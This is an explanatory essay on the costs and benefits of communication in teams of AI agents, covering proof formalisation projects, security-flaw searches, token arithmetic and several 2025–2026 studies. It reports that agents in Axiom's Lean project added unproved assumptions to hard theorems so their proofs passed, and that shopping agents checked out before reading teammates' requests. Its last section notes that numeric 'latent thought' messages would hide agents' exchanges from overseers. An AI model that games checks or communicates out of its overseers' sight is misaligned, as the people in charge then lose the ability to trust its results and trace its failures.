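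Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because the typical agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and relatively high file sharing. Changing the prompt made little difference, whether it let agents form their own teams, prescribed types of team or put one agent in charge as chief executive.

Anthropic doesn't report how much of the code in separate files did the same job. All the games were bad, even when the merge rate was high. Their interfaces were confusing, and they didn't run at a playable speed. Every team had both the forum and the shared code, so the experiment shows how models differ under those conditions, but not what talking or seeing the code each contributed.

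### Searching for flaws together or apart

Talking may carry less risk when agents don't depend on one another's work. Anthropic tested this with a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. It gave 45 agents the same prompt, their own virtual machines and a shared forum, and asked them to review one another's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular parts of the code.

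| Mythos Preview agents | Flaws found | Tokens used | Tokens per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 agents with a forum | 266 | 27 million | about 102,000 |
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | about 310,000 |

Much of the team's apparent threefold advantage in efficiency came from being free to search outside the core directories that the independent agents had to search. About half of the flaws the team found were outside those directories. If we count only the other half but include all the team's tokens, it used about 203,000 tokens per flaw. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable within the core directories.

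The two methods found only 12 flaws in common. The independent agents found nine that the team missed, even though the team found more than twelve times as many overall. Some of the team's agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which may explain why they found different flaws from the independent agents. The team kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate, so it doesn't seem to have been running out of places to look.

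The forum might have helped agents avoid searching the same code, but Anthropic doesn't report how often their searches overlapped. The agent that judged the reports accepted only new flaws, so the total of 266 doesn't include repeats or measure the effort spent on them. A team of silent agents with the same freedom to choose where to search would have been a better comparison. The model also mattered a great deal, since a team of Opus 4.8 agents with the same set-up found only 41 flaws.

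### A thousand agents and one proof

The largest agent teams of autumn 2026 worked on mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Such a proof is a software project with many dependent parts, but Lean makes the parts easier to separate because a theorem's statement specifies exactly what its proof has to establish. One agent can write the proof while another uses the statement without knowing how the proof works. The two agents in the Jinja task had no equally exact description of the function they were both changing.

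Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced a complete Lean proof of the theorem, with 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Dozens of agents, directed by one researcher, wrote it in 11 days. Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) explains that early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively.

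A platform called Prove2Me solved this problem without requiring agents to discuss anything. It kept a graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Any agent could split a statement further, and agents looking for work could search the graph for unproved pieces that were ready. Each statement and its proof had a separate file that compiled independently, so agents rarely needed to edit the same one.

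In November, Anthropic repeated the proof without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. One lead agent and 999 helpers, running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, had to prove 60 statements, including the final theorem. Anthropic prompted the lead to divide the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers to ask the lead about unclear tasks. Each agent worked on its own branch and submitted finished proofs to a shared branch, where a program checked them.

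The agents also shared a database, which they used to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. Martin says Anthropic chose an SQL database partly because it can handle simultaneous writes from 1,000 agents. Like the Git repository behind Carlini's claim files, a database can establish which of several competing claims came first.

The November team finished in 28.7 hours with a third of the output tokens, and its proof was a seventh as long. But it had a newer model, 59 milestones to aim for and 47 lemmas already proved in September, so the result doesn't show that a database works better than Prove2Me. Both teams had some way to track who was doing what, so we can't tell how much work they would have duplicated without one.

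Judging by the token counts, many helpers may not have been busy the whole time. The September team wrote about 6 billion tokens in 11 days, or 23 million an hour. The November team wrote roughly 70 million an hour with at least ten times as many agents, so each agent wrote less than a third as much per hour. Some of this could be idle time, but the newer model may also write more concisely, and compiling a proof takes time without using tokens.

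### When a finished task isn't the one the team needs

Proof teams can also disagree about what to build. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The original proof is about 15,000 pages long, and the Lean version has 43.1 million lines.

*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, the project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, includes the detailed plan the agents started with. The plan drew on 139 papers and books and contained 108 milestones. It also had about 380 specific tasks, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026). Agents claimed tasks through GitHub Issues, a public to-do list where each entry can also hold a discussion. Some agents split theorems into parts, while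 others searched for existing results, wrote proofs or reviewed statements. An agent that needed a theorem nobody had proved yet could ask another agent to prove it.

Under this division of work, agents knew which tasks were theirs, but early on some of them added assumptions to difficult theorems to make them easier to prove. Lean accepted the results because the proofs were valid under those assumptions. Other agents then built on the theorems although nobody had proved the assumptions, and Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines.

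Some duplicated work came from the software the agents used. When an agent changed a basic theorem, Lean might have to recheck everything that depended on it, and Lean couldn't keep up with the agents' output. Engineers added a shared cache so agents could reuse results Lean had already checked. This avoided repeated work without any messages between agents.

According to 机器之心, dozens of agents wrote code all day on 13 October, but the team completed only one milestone. The remaining tasks were so large that agents kept producing valid proofs but could not tell how much closer they were to the result they needed. The communicating pairs that Park and colleagues tested on Terminal-Bench 2.0 may have had the same problem.

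Axiom responded by splitting the tasks into smaller, more precise ones. It also required agents to explain how their smaller proofs would combine to prove the original theorem, so they had to say what they were building as well as which part they had claimed.

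## What does communication cost, and how can the cost be reduced?

Explanations like the ones Axiom required take tokens to write, and every agent that receives one uses more tokens to read it. The break-even rule combined these costs into a single number, c. It is hard to estimate c from a message's length, because most of the cost can come after the recipient first reads it.

### Written once, read many times

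Suppose five agents work in rounds, and in each round every agent broadcasts a 200-token message to the other four. Over 20 rounds, the team writes

5 × 200 × 20 = 20,000 tokens.

The software has to send a language model the whole conversation again with every request. If received messages stay in the conversation, each agent reads 800 tokens of them in round 1, 1,600 in round 2 and 16,000 in round 20. The team therefore processes

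5 × 800 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 840,000 tokens,

or 42 for every token written. Reading each message only once would take 80,000. The count leaves out the agents' instructions, their own messages and the output of their tools, which they also reread.

For n agents, m tokens per message and R rounds, the total is n(n − 1) × m × R(R + 1)/2 tokens. Doubling the number of rounds raises it from 840,000 to 3.28 million, and doubling the number of agents instead raises it to 3.78 million.

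Caching makes rereading cheaper. The provider stores the calculations for text the model has already processed and charges less when a later request begins with the same text, so the software should add new messages at the end. If a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one, the team pays full price for 80,000 tokens and a tenth of it for the other 760,000, which is equivalent to paying for 156,000 new tokens. Caching doesn't shorten the conversation, so in round 20 an agent still has to find what matters among 16,000 tokens of messages.

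Summaries shorten the message history that each agent keeps. For example, after every five rounds, each agent could replace the messages it has received with a running summary of 400 tokens. Agents can also send each message only to the teammate that needs it.

| Method | Tokens read | Cost with caching, in new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every broadcast | 840,000 | 156,000 |
| Summarise every five rounds | 270,000 | 104,400 |
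| Send each message to one teammate | 210,000 | 39,000 |

The agents also have to write the summaries, which takes 6,000 tokens. If a written token costs five times as much as a new token read, the summaries bring the total to 134,400, only 14% less than with caching alone. A summary can also omit a detail a teammate needs, such as whether an option is on or off by default. Sending each message only to the agent that needs it saves far more in this example, provided the sender knows which agent that is.

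Rereading the recipient's conversation can cost more than reading the message itself. *Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other* (SoluTerminal, 2026) describes one company's use of coding agents over a week in November. Turns started by another agent's message made up 57% of its spending on Claude, and turns started by a person about 20%. The median agent-started turn was added to a conversation of about 500,000 tokens. Even if the provider had cached all of that at a tenth of the price, answering a 200-token message would have cost as much as reading 50,000 new tokens. The company's agents have since begun taking shared machine capacity from a lock instead of asking another agent for it, but it is too early to measure the effect. These are one company's own figures, and other teams may spend their tokens very differently.

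### Why tokens per agent can mislead

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that tokens per agent first fall and then rise as a team grows, while the total keeps rising. A simple model gives the same pattern. Suppose a job takes 1 million tokens of work, which the agents divide equally, and each agent uses 10,000 tokens to communicate with each teammate.

| Agents | Tokens per agent | Total tokens |
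|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1.0 million |
| 5 | 240,000 | 1.2 million |
| 10 | 190,000 | 1.9 million |
| 20 | 240,000 | 4.8 million |

In a team of ten, each agent uses the fewest tokens, but the team uses almost twice as many in total as one agent working alone. The extra tokens are justified only if they bring some other benefit, usually a faster finish.

### How much time a team can save

Amdahl's law, from the early days of parallel computing, gives a limit on that saving. If a share p of a job can be divided among n workers and the rest has to be done in order, the speedup is

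1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

Suppose a job takes one agent 100 minutes and 90% of it can be divided among several agents. Five agents finish the divisible part in 18 minutes, but the rest still takes 10, so the job takes 28 minutes and the speedup is 3.57. Adding more agents can't bring the total below 10 minutes.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* compares this law with teams of up to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team had to write 20 short Python functions, and the researchers varied how many depended on earlier ones.

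| Task | Divisible share | Limit with five agents | Limit with any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 90% | 3.57 | 10 |
| Mixed | 50% | 1.67 | 2 |
| Highly serial | 20% | 1.19 | 1.25 |

When software assigned the functions in advance, the teams gained most on the highly parallel tasks and almost nothing on the highly serial ones, as the law predicts. Even on the parallel tasks, the speedup was significantly below the limit. GPT-5.2 and Gemini accounted for most of this shortfall, and Claude's teams were not significantly below the limit.

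The law slightly underestimates the speedup on tasks like these, because it assumes that everyone else waits during the serial part. On the mixed task, one agent could write the chain of ten dependent functions while another wrote the ten independent ones. If all the functions took equally long, two agents would finish in half the time, a speedup of 2, but the formula gives only 1.33. A planner therefore needs to know which functions depend on which, as well as how much of the work can be divided.

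### Assigning the work at the start

In a second experiment, the agents chose their own tasks. In both experiments, every agent saw the status and owner of all 20 tasks each round and could send messages.

| | Assigned in advance | Chosen by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Median speedup over one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Median test failures during the work | 4 | 19 |
| Median wait for the slowest agent, per round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

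With a speedup of 0.88, the typical self-assigned team took about 14% longer than a single agent. Self-assigned teams also sent more messages and had more idle rounds. Their one advantage was that they waited less for slow members, because a fast agent could pick up whatever work was left. That saved about a second a round, far less than the time they lost elsewhere.

The difference would probably be larger if the figures included every run. The researchers repeated runs that reached the round limit and left out those that still failed after two more attempts. All 91 repeats were for self-assigned teams.

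Token use followed the same pattern. In advance-assigned teams, the median gap between the increase in tokens and the speedup was 0.02, so a team that was twice as fast used about twice as many tokens. In self-assigned teams the gap was 1.17, and larger teams used more tokens without getting faster. On serial work, however, advance-assigned teams used 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent for a speedup of 1.13.

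This result doesn't isolate the cost of communication, because the comparison changed who assigned the work, and the extra messages may have resulted from that change. Software also gave each chain of dependent functions to a single agent, which then didn't have to learn from others how the earlier functions worked, while self-assigned teams could split a chain between agents. Isolating the effect of messages would require switching them off in both kinds of team.

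A visible task list didn't prevent clashes in one run. In the first round, all three agents claimed the same task, a function that formats numbers, because they had read the list at the same moment, when the task was still free. One then planned to round to two decimal places and another to three. A convention such as "agent 1 starts with task 1" could have prevented this with almost no communication. In another run, an agent waiting for a teammate sent the same status message 13 rounds in a row, although the task list already showed that the teammate hadn't finished.

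### More turns and just as much repetition

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured overhead and redundancy across a wider range of tasks. The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on up to six benchmarks, including web research, financial analysis, planning in a Minecraft-like game and software repair. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In one, the agents had no contact with each other, and software simply joined their answers together. In the other three, the agents discussed the task as equals, reported to an orchestrator that directed them, or did both.

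| | One agent | No contact | Discussion | Orchestrator | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Overhead | 0% | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| Redundancy | 0 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Success rate | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |

Overhead is the percentage of extra turns compared with one agent. Teams that used discussion took 26.1 turns and one agent took 7.2, an overhead of 263%. Communication doesn't explain all of it, since teams with no contact still had an overhead of 58%. Compared with those teams, discussion added 14.7 turns and raised the success rate by about 11 percentage points, but only to roughly the level that one agent reached in 7.2 turns. The teams with no contact were also a weak baseline, because nothing in the software compared their answers or picked the best one.

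It is less clear how many tokens the extra turns took. Kim and colleagues say that all the systems had the same budget of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per attempt. They also report that a single agent had 2.8 times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as teams that held discussions. Since the single agent and the teams had similar success rates, these statements can't both be true of the same tokens. Kim and colleagues also cite a report by Anthropic that agents use 15 times as many tokens, but they don't give the baseline.

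The redundancy figures are among the few that compare teams with and without communication. Discussion didn't lower redundancy, and an orchestrator lowered it only from 0.48 to 0.41. It is unclear what the figures measure, though, because the paper defines redundancy both as the share of subtasks that more than one agent performed and as how similar the agents' outputs were in meaning. The first definition is close to redundant work, but under the second, a discussion that ends in agreement scores high even if nobody repeated any work.

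The results behind these averages varied widely between tasks. With an orchestrator, success on financial analysis was 80.8% higher than a single agent's, because agents could study regulatory news, company filings and operations separately. In the planning game, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. A single agent could make a wall in three steps: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft. In a team with an orchestrator, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. The lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two jobs didn't need separate agents or messages reporting on them.

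Kim and colleagues conclude that teams rarely help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, and this was their most robust result. They also predict that splitting a fixed budget among more than three or four agents leaves each too little for reasoning. But in their test of larger teams, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents.

### Settling on one idea

Messages can also reduce the variety of approaches a team tries. Suppose a problem has five plausible approaches and only one works. If four agents each pick an approach at random, the chance that at least one picks the right one is 59%. If they talk first and all settle on the same approach, the chance falls to 20%. But if they use the conversation to pick four different approaches, it rises to 80%.

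Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, use the term "idea basin" for a line of reasoning that a team settles into and doesn't leave. They designed a system that tackles hard mathematics problems by exploring alternatives in phases and having a team check each promising answer. They tested it with the model GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in the ArXivMath set.

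| Organisation | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Independent agents | 35% |
| Team of four | 57% |
| Phased system | 78% |

The ordinary team still did better than the independent agents, so the benefits of working together outweighed any loss from converging. The rates correspond to 8, 13 and 18 problems, a small sample. The phased system also added organised checking, so these results can't show how much of its advantage came from keeping more ideas under consideration.

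In another of their tests, ten agents worked either as one group or as several separate teams. Choosing the better structure improved results by up to 13 percentage points, but which one was better depended on the task.

Redundancy measures would probably miss this kind of loss, because four agents working on different steps of the same wrong approach don't repeat each other. It is therefore risky to judge communication only by how much duplicated work it prevents. Anthropic's search for security flaws gives some reason to keep a few agents apart from the team, since the independent agents found some flaws that the team had missed.

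### Sending only when confident

An agent can also save its teammates' attention by speaking only when it has something useful to say. *CommCP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to household robots. Each robot has to answer its own questions about a home, such as whether the television is on. It knows the other robots' questions but can't see through their cameras. When it sees a sofa, it has to decide whether to tell a robot that is looking for the television.

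Language models often give high probabilities to wrong answers, so a fixed rule such as "send if 90% sure" may not mean much. CommCP uses conformal prediction, a method that sets the threshold from examples with known answers:

1. **Collect examples.** The researchers took pairs of objects, one that a robot sees and one that its teammate wants, from 20 scanned homes and labelled how they were related.
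2. **Score them.** For each pair, a language model reasons about the objects and then picks one of four letters. A means that they are the same object, B that the wanted object is probably nearby, C that they aren't strongly related, and D that the object is too common to be informative. The score is the probability the model gives to its letter.
3. **Set a threshold.** The researchers choose an acceptable error rate, such as 5%, and calculate a threshold from the example scores, separately for A and B.
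4. **Filter.** During the task, the robot keeps only the A and B answers that reach their threshold.
5. **Send or stay silent.** If any answers remain, the robot puts the objects and their position into a fixed sentence. If none do, it sends nothing.

A small example shows where conformal prediction's guarantee comes from. Suppose there are 19 examples, the acceptable error rate is 10%, and the two lowest scores for correct answers are 0.35 and 0.52. The threshold is then the second-lowest score, 0.52. If the next case is like the examples, its correct answer's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions relative to the other 19. Only two of those positions are below 0.52, so the correct answer passes at least 90% of the time.

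*CommCP* describes a method that differs from this standard one. For a 5% error rate, it sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the example scores, where the standard method would use about the 5th. Taken literally, that would block nearly all correct answers as well as wrong ones. The paper's formula for the guarantee also uses the threshold where the chosen success rate would normally go. These may be errors in the text and not in the software, but anyone copying the method should check.

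The standard guarantee limits how often a robot withholds a correct answer, but not how often it sends a wrong one. If the model is equally confident about sofas and bathtubs, both will pass. The guarantee also holds only if the new homes are like the example homes, so robots in an office would need new examples.

Zhang and colleagues report that the robots answered more questions and explored more efficiently than they did with the comparison methods. The main benefit is that a robot avoids crossing the house in response to an irrelevant message. Any saving in tokens is doubtful, because the sender has to reason about every object it sees before deciding whether to send a single sentence.

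### Reading before acting

A message that arrives after its recipient has acted uses tokens without helping the team. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) measured how often this happens when personal assistants make a group booking or order food together. Each agent served a different user with different wishes, so the teams were not fully cooperative. In every scenario, one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish.

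The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in 94–99% of the runs that ended in an order. But the request was in the agent's input when it ordered in only 47–67% of those runs, depending on the model. The order matched the request 56–68% of the time when the request was in the input, and 19–36% of the time when it wasn't.

The researchers then changed the ordering software so that an agent couldn't check out while it had unread messages. They reran the failed episodes and counted how many now met the request. Since results vary between runs, some would have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, so the researchers also reran the same episodes without the software change.

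| Change | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent can check out | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No checkout with unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, plus notes on each item and confirmation by its owner | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Blocking early checkout recovered about 30 percentage points more of the failed runs than retrying them did. Putting one agent in charge of checkout made no real difference, presumably because that agent could also check out too early. In a separate test, written rules against checking out early and overriding others helped Claude's teams, but the teams still did much worse than a single agent that served everyone. Software that forces agents to read messages seems more dependable than an instruction to read them. It would still need a time limit, because a teammate who kept sending messages could otherwise block the order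 indefinitely.

### Replacing conversation with records and rules

*Worse Together* found that teams of agents that could message each other did not always do better than teams that couldn't. Paliskara and colleagues simulated a clinic in which each of 17 to 52 callers had a separate agent, and the agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar and rebook the patients they displaced. All the agents shared the calendar and patient notes, whether or not they could send messages. The study is therefore a rare direct test of adding messages to a shared record.

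The silent teams did as well as the teams that could talk, or better, for four of the five models. With Opus 5, they succeeded with 81.0% of urgent patients, compared with 69.5% for the talking teams. GPT-5.6 Terra did about 3 points better with messages. The notes and calendar are mainly traces because they are part of the clinic's work, but an agent may also write something in a note only to inform others.

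Messages helped a great deal in another of the simulations, where 4 to 16 agents had no such notes and shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible value with messages and 7% without, while a single agent that handled everyone's jobs achieved 64%. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16.

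This was partly a failure to set priorities. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent. In a related task, four agents competed to get software changes merged before a deadline. Opus 5 teams merged 81% of the possible value. With a lead, a stated priority order and an early decision to drop the last change, they merged 97%, and they did about as well with the priority order and no lead. Like the rules that a language model prepares before a task, a priority order takes a few tokens to state and replaces a discussion that each agent would otherwise have to read.

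Conversation takes many tokens. Running 74 scenarios once with talking teams of Opus 5 took about 3.4 billion tokens, and running every arrangement, including the single agents and the silent teams, took 5.4 billion in total.

### Passing internal states instead of words

Another way to shorten what agents read is to stop using words. Before a language model produces its next token, it represents the text so far as long lists of numbers. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration*, developed a method for passing information between agents in that form:

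1. After each agent has written a reply, the software copies the model's internal state at the last token.
2. A separate network compresses the states of all the agents into a smaller set of values, which the paper calls latent thoughts. The researchers train it so that each value affects as few parts of the states as possible.
3. The software works out which values bear on which agents and gives each agent the relevant ones.
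4. It adds them in front of the agent's next input, again as numbers, where they influence the next reply.

Suppose two agents each recommend a way to get to the airport. One chooses a car because it is fast and has room for luggage, and the other chooses a train because it is fast and punctual. The method should find one value for speed, which both agents share, and a separate value for each agent's other reason.

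Zheng and colleagues prove that this separation is possible if the internal states H come from the hidden values Z through a function, H = f(Z), that loses no information, and if the states vary enough to show which values affect which agents. The network can then separate shared values from private ones and identify which agents hold each value. It is an assumption that the states of a real language model meet these conditions, although the researchers report that their method improved collaboration in tests.

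This is still explicit communication by the definition used so far, since the values exist only to inform. The agents still write replies in each round, so any saving comes from what their teammates no longer have to read. The software also needs access to the models' internal states, which many commercial providers don't offer, and someone has to train the compressing network.

The larger drawback may be for the people in charge, who would find only lists of numbers in the log. The proof recovers the values only up to relabelling, so nothing marks one as "speed" and another as "luggage". Khatua and colleagues could trace failures by reading the agents' conversations, but with this method they would first have had to work out what each number meant.
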